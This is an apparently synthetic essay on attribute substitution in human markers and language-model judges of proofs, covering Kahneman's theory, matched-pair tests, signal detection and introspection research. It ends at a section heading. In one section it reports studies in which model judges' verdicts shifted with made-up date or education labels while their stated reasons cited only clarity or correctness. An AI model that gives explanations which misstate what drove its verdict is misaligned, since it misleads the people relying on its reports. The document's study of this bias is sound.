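# Attribute substitution in human and model judges of reasoning quality

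## What attribute substitution is and why judging a proof invites it

Attribute substitution is answering a question about one property by judging another, easier property, without noticing the replacement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed it in 2002 as the common mechanism behind many errors of intuitive judgment. Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002) gives the example of asking people what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Some may base their percentage on how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind, while believing they have estimated a frequency.

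Attribute substitution seems likely when someone judges a piece of reasoning. It is hard to tell whether an argument holds, but easier to tell whether it looks like a proof, whether its writer sounds sure and whether it ends on the right answer. In ordinary work, the answers to these easier questions often agree with the answer to the hard one. The problem applies to teachers and examiners who mark mathematics. It may also apply to language models, which developers now use to grade mathematical work, including work by other models.

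### The three conditions

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, separated two properties. The *target attribute* is the one the judge means to assess. The *heuristic attribute* is the easier one that the judge assesses in its place. Lee (2019), in *An indirect debiasing method*, lists their conditions for a substitution:

1. The target attribute is relatively inaccessible, meaning that it does not come to mind without effort.
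2. The heuristic attribute is highly accessible.
3. Reflective thinking ("System 2" in their terms, as against the fast and automatic "System 1") fails to reject the substitute.

Accessibility depends partly on the kind of property. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) lists some that people register automatically, including size, similarity, surprisingness and whether a thing is good or bad. Accessibility also depends on what a person has just been thinking about. In one survey the paper describes, college students rated their happiness with life in general and reported how many dates they'd had in the last month. The two answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. Presumably the students who were asked about dating first had their love lives in mind and rated those instead.

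People check their intuitive answers less carefully than one might expect. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but simple addition rules it out, because the total would then be $1.20. Yet 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. On Kahneman's account, people who substitute understand which question they have to answer but don't notice that they are answering a different one, and when they do notice, they adjust the answer or drop it.

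Lee tried to manipulate the conditions for substitution in experiments. Students chose between a tray with 1 red jelly bean in 10 and a tray with 9 in 100. Drawing a red bean won a lottery ticket. The second tray has more red beans but worse odds. Among 84 students, flashing words such as "probability" and "ratio" for 20 milliseconds during an earlier task cut the share who chose the worse tray from 45% to 24%. In a second experiment, flashing words such as "many" and "numerous" had no effect, which fits the idea that number was already accessible. In a third, on a different problem, the benefit disappeared when participants had to hold a nine-digit number in memory. The support is modest because the samples were small and the first result only just reached significance (p = .039).

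### Tom W.

The evidence that Kahneman calls the most direct is about thirty years older than the theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, put questions about nine fields of graduate study to three groups:

- 69 people estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the US were in each field.
- 65 people read a personality sketch of one Tom W., an intelligent and orderly man with a dull writing style, a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. They ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each.
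- 114 graduate students in psychology read the same sketch, together with a note that a psychologist had written it from projective tests (tests that interpret a person's responses to ambiguous material) while Tom was in high school. They ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one now.

The psychology students did not trust such tests. Their median guess was that predictions based on them would pick the right field 23% of the time. With evidence that weak, a sound forecast stays close to the base rates, that is, to how many students each field has. The forecasts went elsewhere, as the mean answers for six of the fields show (rank 1 is the most similar or most likely):

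| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, judged likelihood correlated at .97 with similarity and at −.65 with the estimated share of students. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the first group had estimated that humanities and education, counted as one field, had nearly three times as many students.

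Two features of the design make this result hard to explain in other ways. The sketch fits the smaller fields better than the larger ones, so a forecast can't follow both resemblance and base rates. People could also use base rates when they had nothing else. In a follow-up, participants who knew only that Don was a graduate student gave likelihood rankings that correlated at .74 with the base rates. However, the near-perfect correlation between resemblance and the forecasts was calculated from group averages, so it doesn't show how closely each individual followed resemblance. Psychologists still argue over how much the theory explains.

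### Proofs and their judges

An argument is *valid* when every step follows from what came before and the whole proves the stated claim, so a flawless proof of a different claim is not valid. *Proof validation* is reading a proof to decide whether it is valid. A *marker* is a person who grades mathematical work. Weber (2008) explains that teachers need to be able to validate proofs because they have to decide whether a student's proof is acceptable and give feedback when it isn't. A *cue* is any feature of the work or its source that a judge can see without checking the reasoning, such as neat notation or a confident tone.

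A *model judge* is a language model used to grade or compare pieces of work, a practice many papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In grading and on benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems), a model judge reads an answer, often alongside a reference solution or a list of marking rules, and returns a score or a preference. In training, developers use those scores to select examples for a model to imitate, or as a reward that the model is trained to increase.

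Model judges are attractive because they scale. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) explains that one judge can cover many tasks without a purpose-built metric for each, and that its verdicts often agree closely with human preferences. That agreement is doubtful evidence that a model can judge proofs. If human markers substitute neatness for validity, a model that reproduces their verdicts will reproduce the substitution too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, notes that their outputs often appear coherent and plausible even when they are wrong, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to check the judge.

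### Two arguments about multiples of 3

*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) analyses four student arguments for the theorem that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The tidy argument and the untidy argument below adapt two of those four and exaggerate the difference in presentation.

The tidy argument:

> *Proof.*
> (1) Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3.
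> (2) Then n = 3m for some positive integer m.
> (3) Squaring both sides, we obtain n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
> (4) Since 3m² is an integer, n² is clearly a multiple of 3, exactly as required.
> (5) Hence n is a multiple of 3, which completes the proof. ∎

The untidy argument:

> (1) say n ISNT a multiple of 3
> (2) then its 1 or 2 more than one so 3k+1 or 3k+2, k can be 0 (i think thats everything)
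> (3) 3k+1 squared, 9k²+6k+1, 3 goes into the first two, 1 left over so no
> (4) other one 9k²+12k+4, 4 is 3+1 so 1 left over again
> (5) so n² isnt a multiple of 3 but it was meant to be. so n has to be

The untidy argument is valid. A positive integer that isn't a multiple of 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and in both cases its square leaves a remainder of 1. So n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is. (The student's original took 3k to be positive, which strictly leaves out n = 1 and n = 2. Letting k be 0 repairs that.)

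The tidy argument is invalid. Line 2 is the theorem's conclusion, given without a reason. Lines 3 and 4 start from n = 3m and show that n² is a multiple of 3, which is the converse of the theorem. Line 5 repeats line 2.

Replacing 3 with 4 throughout makes the fault easier to see. The tidy argument still reads just as well, but its conclusion is now false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. The untidy argument fails under the same change, as it should, because one of its cases becomes n = 4k+2, whose square, 16k²+16k+4, is a multiple of 4.

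| | Tidy argument | Untidy argument |
|---|---|---|
| Visible at a glance | Full sentences, standard notation, an end-of-proof mark | Abbreviations, missing apostrophes, no layout |
| | "Clearly", "exactly as required" | "I think that's everything" |
| | First line matches the "if" part of the theorem, last line the "then" part | First line denies what the theorem concludes |
| | A true theorem, correct algebra | A true theorem, correct algebra |
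| Needs checking | Does line 2 follow from line 1? | Do the two cases cover every n that isn't a multiple of 3? |
| | Which implication do lines 3 and 4 prove? | Does each square leave a remainder of 1? |
| | | Does ruling out these cases prove the theorem? |

The algebra is correct in both arguments, so a marker who checks every equation in the tidy one, and nothing else, will find no mistake. The tidy argument's opening and closing lines are also correct. Selden and Selden call these lines a proof framework, the part that a writer can produce from the wording of a theorem without understanding all the mathematical terms in it.

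### The conditions applied to a person

The tidy argument's validity is hard to judge because the flaw is a missing reason at line 2. The reader has to notice the omission, and supplying the reason would amount to proving the theorem. Selden and Selden describe validation as often much longer and more complex than the written proof, and it can require the reader to construct smaller proofs that the text leaves out.

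An easier question is how much the argument resembles a typical proof, which is close to the question about Tom W. The tidy argument resembles one closely. Kahneman lists similarity among the properties that people register without trying, along with a general sense that a thing is good or bad, and neat work presumably makes that sense more favorable.

Kahneman argues that people are more likely to catch a misjudgment when something draws their attention to the factor they have neglected. Nothing in the tidy argument draws attention to the word "then" in line 2, so the reflective check is less likely to catch the mistake. Time pressure weakens the check further, and a marker with a stack of scripts is usually short of time.

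Expertise ought to help, because practice makes new things accessible. Kahneman gives the example of a chess master who walks past a game and announces mate in three. An experienced marker may likewise recognise a converse on sight and not need a substitute. But people don't always use the skills they have. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 participants at meetings of mathematical psychologists, some of whom had written statistics texts. The respondents put too much confidence in small samples, although most of them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation.

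Substitution doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. If most of the neat scripts in a class are valid, a marker who judges by neatness will usually be right. *Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts whether the arguments in a given body of work are valid. A marker can rely on neatness for years without trouble, until a neat but invalid argument comes up.

### The conditions applied to a model

Kahneman and Frederick built the theory for people and supported it with experiments on people. Applied to a model judge, it is a hypothesis about behaviour: verdicts will follow cues where they ought to follow validity. The hypothesis doesn't assume that a model has two mental systems, or that anything inside it notices or fails to notice a swap. So each condition needs a version that an experimenter can observe:

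- Validity is hard to reach if the judge's verdicts are unreliable when the cues give no help.
- A cue is accessible if changing the cue alone, with the reasoning left as it was, shifts the verdict.
- The substitution goes uncorrected if the shift survives into the final verdict, even when the judge has room to work through the argument first.

If the hypothesis is right, a model judge will accept the tidy argument about multiples of 3 more often than the same five lines written untidily, and will reject the untidy one too often.

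Attribute substitution has been applied to a language model before. It inspired a test in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) of Codex, an early model for writing computer code. The prompts asked for a function whose name conflicted with its task, such as one called "product_plus_2" that was supposed to sum its inputs, and the experimenters checked whether the code did what the name suggested. Codex was writing code rather than judging it, but the theory was used for the same purpose, as a source of guesses about outputs.

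*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judging more directly by attaching made-up dates and sources to answers. The model judges consistently favoured answers with a recent date, but explained their verdicts by qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* also kept the content identical while varying the labels, and found that some models with downloadable weights occasionally mentioned the cue, while closed commercial models were less open about it. This silence resembles the human case, in which people don't know that they have answered a different question. However, a model's written explanation may not describe what produced its verdict, so leaving out the cue can't be equated with a person's failure to notice one.

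## How to tell whether a judge has substituted a cue for validity

Suppose a marker wrongly passes the tidy argument about multiples of 3 and wrongly fails the untidy one. These errors could come from judging by tidiness or from checking both arguments badly, because the arguments also use different methods and are difficult in different places.

A *matched pair*, two versions of one argument with the same validity that differ in a single cue, avoids this problem. For the tidy argument, the second version would be the same five lines written untidily. If a judge accepts one version more often than the other over many such pairs, the cue is responsible. This result doesn't show whether the judge ignores the logic altogether or only lets neatness settle close calls, and these problems probably need different remedies.

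### Three accounts of a cue's influence

In *full replacement*, the strict form of attribute substitution, the verdict depends only on the cue. A marker who judges proofs only by their polish accepts polished invalid proofs as often as polished valid ones.

In *weighting*, the judge both checks the argument and gives credit for the cue on every item. For example, an examiner might unintentionally add a couple of points for presentation.

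In *tie-breaking*, the judge checks the reasoning first and uses the cue only when the check leaves doubt. If the check finds a definite error, polish does not affect the verdict.

| | Full replacement | Weighting | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the judge separate valid from invalid proofs that are equally polished? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does polish raise the acceptance rate? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through doubtful cases |
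| Does polish raise the score of a proof with a glaring error? | Yes | Yes | No |

Full replacement is easy to tell from weighting and tie-breaking, but those two are harder to tell from each other because they can produce identical verdicts. Suppose a marker checks each proof and forms an impression of its strength, from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 60. A marker who adds 10 points for polish will pass polished proofs from 50 upwards and plain ones from 60. A marker who passes everything from 60 upwards, fails everything below 50, and decides the rest by polish will pass exactly the same proofs.

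An experimenter can tell the two markers apart by asking for scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A polished proof that the check scores at 20 gets 30 from the first marker and 20 from the second. Adding more cues also separates them. If a confident tone is worth another 10 points, the first marker will now pass proofs from 40 upwards, while the second still fails everything below 50. With enough cues, a proof could therefore pass the first marker even though that marker had seen what was wrong with it.

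### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a judge tells valid from invalid work from how readily the judge accepts work of any kind. It starts from two proportions. H is the share of valid arguments that the judge accepts. F is the share of invalid arguments that the judge accepts, or the *false acceptance rate*. *Discriminability* (d′) and the *decision criterion* (c) are then:

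d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of proof strength are normally distributed for both valid and invalid proofs, with the same spread but different averages, and that the judge accepts any proof whose impression exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the two averages is d′, which is 0 for a judge who can't tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The criterion c is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a judge with a lower c accepts proofs more readily.

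Suppose a marker reads plain versions of 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs. Later, with no memory of the first round, the marker reads polished versions of all 200.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Polished | 90 | 45 | 1.41 | −0.58 | 72.5% |

For the polished versions, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.45) is −0.13. Their difference is d′ = 1.41, and the negative of half their sum is c = −0.58.

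Polish barely changed the marker's ability to separate good proofs from bad ones, but it made the marker much more likely to accept a proof. With 100 proofs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 is well within sampling error. These results rule out full replacement and fit either weighting or tie-breaking.

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. The marker wrongly accepts 15 more invalid proofs and rightly accepts 10 more valid ones, and these changes nearly cancel only because half the proofs are valid. If one proof in ten were valid, the same acceptance rates would lower accuracy from 71% to 58.5%.

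The calculation has to hold the cue constant. A marker who accepted 85% of polished proofs and 40% of plain ones without reading them would have a d′ of 0 among polished proofs alone, and also among plain proofs alone. But if every valid proof were polished and every invalid one plain, the same marker's d′ would be 1.29, nearly as high as that of the marker who does check.

Averages can also hide a judge that only occasionally replaces validity with a cue. Suppose a marker checks four proofs in five, accepting 80% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones, and judges every fifth proof on looks alone, passing it if it's polished and failing it if it's plain. Then d′ is 1.15 for polished work and 1.06 for plain work, while c is −0.42 and 0.17, much as if the marker weighed polish alongside validity in every proof. Planting glaring errors would reveal the difference, because this marker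 would pass about a fifth of the polished proofs that contain one.

### When relying on a cue is sound

A cue can be a source of error and still be evidence of validity. If neat work is more often valid, a judge who ignores neatness loses useful information.

Suppose that 80% of the neat scripts in a class are valid, and 40% of the untidy ones. A marker's check is imperfect. It turns up no fault in 80% of valid proofs and in 30% of invalid ones, regardless of neatness. Bayes' rule, which combines earlier odds with new evidence, then gives the chance that a script is valid:

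| | Marker finds no fault | Marker finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neat script | 91% | 53% |
| Untidy script | 64% | 16% |

A marker who wants to be right as often as possible should pass a neat script even after finding an apparent fault in it, because the fault is slightly more likely to be the marker's own mistake. This is correct weighting, since a Bayesian calculation uses both the cue (neatness) and the marker's check on every item.

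*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a rule of thumb that ignores some of the available information can be more accurate than a fuller analysis, and that researchers should study which environments suit which rule. A marker who checks validity poorly but has a cue that predicts it well might do best by relying on the cue alone.

A shift on matched pairs proves that the cue matters, but not that the judge has reasoned badly. Researchers can go further by telling the judge that neatness was assigned at random and therefore carries no information about validity. A judge who was using neatness as evidence should then stop. If the judge has substituted neatness for validity without noticing, the shift should persist.

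There is also reason to want verdicts free of the cue, even where the cue is informative. Whoever receives the verdict can usually see that the script is neat, and asked a marker to learn something they couldn't infer from its neatness. A cue can also lose its validity once writers learn that it raises their marks.

### Asking the judge

Asking a marker whether they passed a proof for its looks is simple but can be unreliable. The marker might admit it or reveal it in the reasons they give, though Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people's reports about what influenced them are often wrong.

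In the best-known study, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, closer to marking, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings, and the students who saw the cold version even reported the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. A marker may make the same mistake with a messy script,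 believing that they dislike it because its reasoning is hard to follow when their dislike has made the reasoning seem hard to follow.

Asking judges directly whether a cue influenced them doesn't reliably reveal whether it did. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When asked about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs had plausibly influenced.

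People also report influences that weren't there. In a study with 152 students, some read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Others read the passage without its description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

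That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They argue that people explain a judgment by consulting a theory about what usually causes such judgments, rather than by looking inward and observing what caused it. The report is accurate when the theory is right. If they are right, a marker who has passed a proof will say that the reasoning was sound, because sound reasoning is supposed to earn a pass.

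The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which might exaggerate the failure rate, although they add that their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking study concerns the psychological causes of a decision, and that people could be ignorant of those causes and still be able to introspect on the deciding itself. That may be right, but we still can't rely on the marker's testimony to detect substitution, because we need to know what caused the verdict.

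### What model judges mention

*The Silent Judge* and *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by overlapping teams, measured how often model judges mention a label that changed their verdicts. Each judge read a question or story prompt with two responses, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The judge's prompt also included a line of text about each response, for instance that it dated from 2025 or from 1950. The experimenters then swapped the labels and kept everything else the same, including the order of the responses. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers from Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a benchmark of short creative writing.

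In *The Silent Judge*, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 response 72% of the time when that response was labeled with the recent date and 42% of the time when it was labeled with the old one. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those attributions were swapped. None of the explanations in any condition mentioned a label.

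*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results on LitBench for dates and for education, where the labels described authors as "educated" or "uneducated". Shifts are in percentage points towards the recent or educated label, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the label:

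| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but they report the difference between two selection rates. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in that difference, so a shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of every 100 verdicts changed.

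The models mentioned the labels more often when judging factual answers. On ELI5, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the label didn't mean resisting it. The same two models mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their ELI5 explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved their verdicts by 0 and −3 points. As with the stockings and the messy crib, judges can omit a cue that influenced them or mention one that didn't.

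The models' silence about the label is weak evidence, because the prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity, and the answer format put the choice before the reason. They presumably wrote each explanation to fit a choice they had already made, in the prompt's terms. Nobody asked them whether the label had mattered, although the interviewers did ask a similar question of the people who chose stockings. The two papers also share most of their GPT-4o figures, so they count as one body of evidence. All the models are now more than a year old, and none of them was judging proofs. Because the pairs have no independently correct choice, we can't calculate d′ or say which of the three accounts fits.

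Relying on the labels may have been rational here too. A label saying that an expert wrote an answer might well predict a better answer, and the judges could not have known that the labels were made up. Even so, an explanation that cites only clarity misleads its reader about why one answer won.

### Whether "substitution" can explain any error

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, criticised Kahneman and Tversky's research programme six years before attribute substitution had a name, but his main objection also applies to it. He argued that heuristics such as representativeness, which means judging by resemblance as people did with Tom W., explain too little because nobody has specified when or how they operate, and too much because one of them will fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can put neglect of base rates down to representativeness, and too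 much weight on base rates down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value. Gigerenzer compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties".

When a marker gets a verdict wrong, it's easy to name a cue afterwards that explains it. If the marker passes a neat but invalid proof, we can say the marker substituted neatness for validity. If the marker fails a neat and valid proof, we can say that perhaps the marker substituted length, or familiarity of method. Every script has some easily seen property that matches the verdict it got.

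Kahneman and Tversky answered, in a passage Gigerenzer quotes, that representativeness doesn't need to be defined beforehand because experiments can measure it. The Tom W. study measured it by using separate groups, and an experimenter could likewise have one group of markers rate the polish of each proof and another judge its validity. Gigerenzer replied that measurement is a fair place to start, but that researchers eventually have to say what process they are measuring.

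The three accounts help because they make different predictions about d′ and about scores, but they don't predict which cue a judge will use. The experimenter therefore has to name the cue and the direction of its effect before seeing any verdicts, and accept that the hypothesis has failed if the matched pairs show no shift.

Gigerenzer also objected to what Kahneman and Tversky counted as an error. In a well-known problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist. Most then say it is more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky called this a fallacy, because two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Gigerenzer pointed out that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English. When experimenters asked about frequencies instead, the error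 rate fell from about 85% to 20% or less.

A marker asked "Is this a good proof?" could reasonably take clarity into account, and penalising a messy proof would then not be substitution. A fair test of substitution has to ask specifically whether the proof is valid.

### Whether people sense the swap

Attribute substitution is supposed to happen without the person noticing. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this with the bat-and-ball problem in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*. Their 248 students also solved a control problem, which asked how much a banana costs if a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. Subtracting $2 from $2.90 gives the right answer, and there is nothing to substitute. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

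Of the students, 98% solved the control problem and 21% solved the bat-and-ball problem, where nearly all the wrong answers were 10 cents. The students who gave that answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the control problem, which suggests that they had some sense it might be wrong.

In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University. Half of them solved the problem this time, possibly because some had seen it before. Those who answered 10 cents were again less confident, while those who answered correctly were almost equally confident on the two problems.

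Problems that set a description against base rates, as the Tom W. study did, give similar results. In *Biased but in Doubt*, participants solved 20% of the problems in which the two conflicted but 95% of those in which they agreed, and their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflicting problems. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* found average confidence of 78 for stereotyped answers to conflicting problems and 87 for correct answers to problems without a conflict.

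It is less clear how much people notice the substitution. The phrase "costs $1 more than" makes the bat-and-ball problem harder to read than the control, and that alone might lower confidence. Machalani and colleagues warn that confidence ratings may not measure sensitivity to substitution.

What people sense often isn't enough to make them change their answer. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies, mostly on the bat and ball, with 72,310 participants. One version, which *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reproduces, stated the correct answer and asked people to type it in, and 23% still got it wrong. When the researchers told online participants that the answer was not 10 cents, nearly half still answered 10 cents, according to the psychologist Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*.

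CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes another of their experiments. They told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and let another group arrive at those prices by solving the problem. They then asked both groups whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group said yes, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that the prices did differ by $100. A marker who has already decided that a proof is fine may likewise try to defend its weak step when checking it. Meyer also reports that time pressure made people much worse at the problem, but that encouraging them to take longer helped little.

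It's doubtful that the bat-and-ball error is attribute substitution. Byrd's summary notes that most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that they often know they did. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* argues that they have done the wrong calculation rather than substituted an intuitive impression for an analytic one, because most people give exactly the same answer, whereas impressions would vary. A marker who goes by neatness isn't doing that kind of calculation, so the bat-and-ball results are an uncertain guide to what markers notice.

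The claim that substitution goes wholly unnoticed therefore looks too strong for people, and it was never testable in that form for models. The behavioural claim doesn't depend on it, so an experimenter can still name a cue in advance, vary it in matched pairs, and see whether verdicts change and whether d′ stays above zero. Only a d′ near zero with the cue held constant would show full replacement. The confidence results suggest also recording how sure the judge is of each verdict. If markers are less sure of the neat invalid proofs they pass than of the neat valid ones, their lower confidence could show which scripts need a second reading.

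## What checking a proof requires and how often judges manage it

Judges need cues mainly because validity is hard to check. Studies of how mathematicians and students read proofs show in some detail why, and recent tests show that model judges also often misjudge validity.

### Checking one step

Written proofs leave out many of their reasons, and the reader has to supply them. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) divides the work on each line into three tasks. The reader has to notice that the line needs a justification, infer which justification the writer had in mind, and test whether it holds.

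One of the arguments in their study claims to prove that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4, as 5, 13 and 17 are. In condensed form:

> (1) Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
> (2) List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
> (3) Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4.
> (4) Then a is one more than a multiple of 4.
> (5) Any number that is one more than a multiple of 4 has a prime factor of the same kind.
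> (6) But no prime on the list divides a, since each divides the product and none divides 4.
> (7) So a has no prime factor of that kind, which is a contradiction.

Line 3 only defines a, so it needs no justification. Line 4 needs one, which the reader can supply. Each prime on the list leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, a product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder.

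Line 5 also needs a justification, but it is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The argument therefore fails, although the theorem is true. Perhaps the writer thought that if every prime factor left remainder 3, the product would too.

A reader can go wrong at any of the three tasks. Line 5 sounds like a textbook fact, so some readers won't ask for a reason. Others may confuse it with a similar true statement, that any number three more than a multiple of 4 has a prime factor of the same kind. A reader who tests line 5 on 5, 13 and 17 will find it holds each time, and would have to try 9 or 21 to see the problem.

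In Weber's 2008 study, eight mathematicians thought aloud while validating proofs. When they couldn't see the reason for a step, they sometimes tested it on examples or settled for an informal argument instead of reconstructing what the writer had meant. They were then asking whether the step seemed true, which is easier than asking whether it followed. Presumably they knew they were doing this, in which case it isn't attribute substitution.

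### Reading for structure

Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, another mathematics education researcher, later called this line-by-line reading "zooming in" and distinguished it from "zooming out". A reader who zooms out groups the lines into a few large steps and asks whether those steps together would prove the theorem.

Neither reading line by line nor reading for the overall plan is enough alone. The argument about primes assumes a finite list, builds a number that nothing on the list divides, and reaches a contradiction. This plan is sound and closely resembles Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The fault is in line 5, and only a close reading reveals it. A reader has to consider the tidy argument about multiples of 3 as a whole to see that it proves the converse.

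Reading for structure also seems more prone to substitution, because a hurried reader could end up judging whether the argument looks like a proof by contradiction instead of whether it proves the theorem.

### Six arguments, thirty readers

Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates, all from Loughborough University in England. Each participant sat alone at a screen with a hidden eye-tracker, read six purported proofs at their own pace, and judged each one valid or invalid. The first four were the student arguments about multiples of 3 that Selden and Selden had used. The researchers presented the other two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

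| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3: confused algebra | 0 | 9 |
| Multiples of 3: the original of the untidy argument | 7 | 11 |
| Multiples of 3: goes from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" without a reason | 5 | 4 |
| Multiples of 3: the original of the tidy argument | 0 | 11 |
| The integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
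| Infinitely many primes one more than a multiple of 4 | 0 | 8 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the confused algebra, the original of the tidy argument, and the one about primes. The mathematicians rejected these every time. The undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). They accepted the original of the untidy argument, the one argument that Selden and Selden regarded as a real proof, not much more often (61%). These rates give a d′ of only about 0.2, but one valid argument is far too few for a reliable figure.

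Other studies also find that students do badly. The eight undergraduates in Selden and Selden's study did no better than chance on the first four arguments when they worked without help. Weber later studied successful undergraduates and found that few of them thought examples could prove a general claim, but many still accepted invalid deductive arguments as proofs.

The eye-tracking data gave some evidence about why. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and the mathematicians spent 45%. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on formulae (370 and 349 seconds), so the percentages differed because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. This fits Selden and Selden's suggestion that students attend to the surface of an argument. The students may also have found the formulae harder, since their eyes rested on them for longer at a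 time.

The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the students. Nearly all the extra movements were between consecutive lines, as you would expect if they were looking for why each line follows from the one before.

To test this, Inglis and Alcock returned to the argument about primes and counted how often a reader looked from a line to the previous one and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a justification than at those that didn't, and the students 5.0 more times. Six transitions needed a justification and only two didn't, so if these counts are totals, a general habit of looking back would account for some of the gap.

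Both groups looked back more where a justification was missing, so the students may have noticed that one was needed but put less effort into finding it. If so, they struggled mainly with the second and third tasks, which would give them a reason to answer an easier question instead.

### Whether mathematicians skim first

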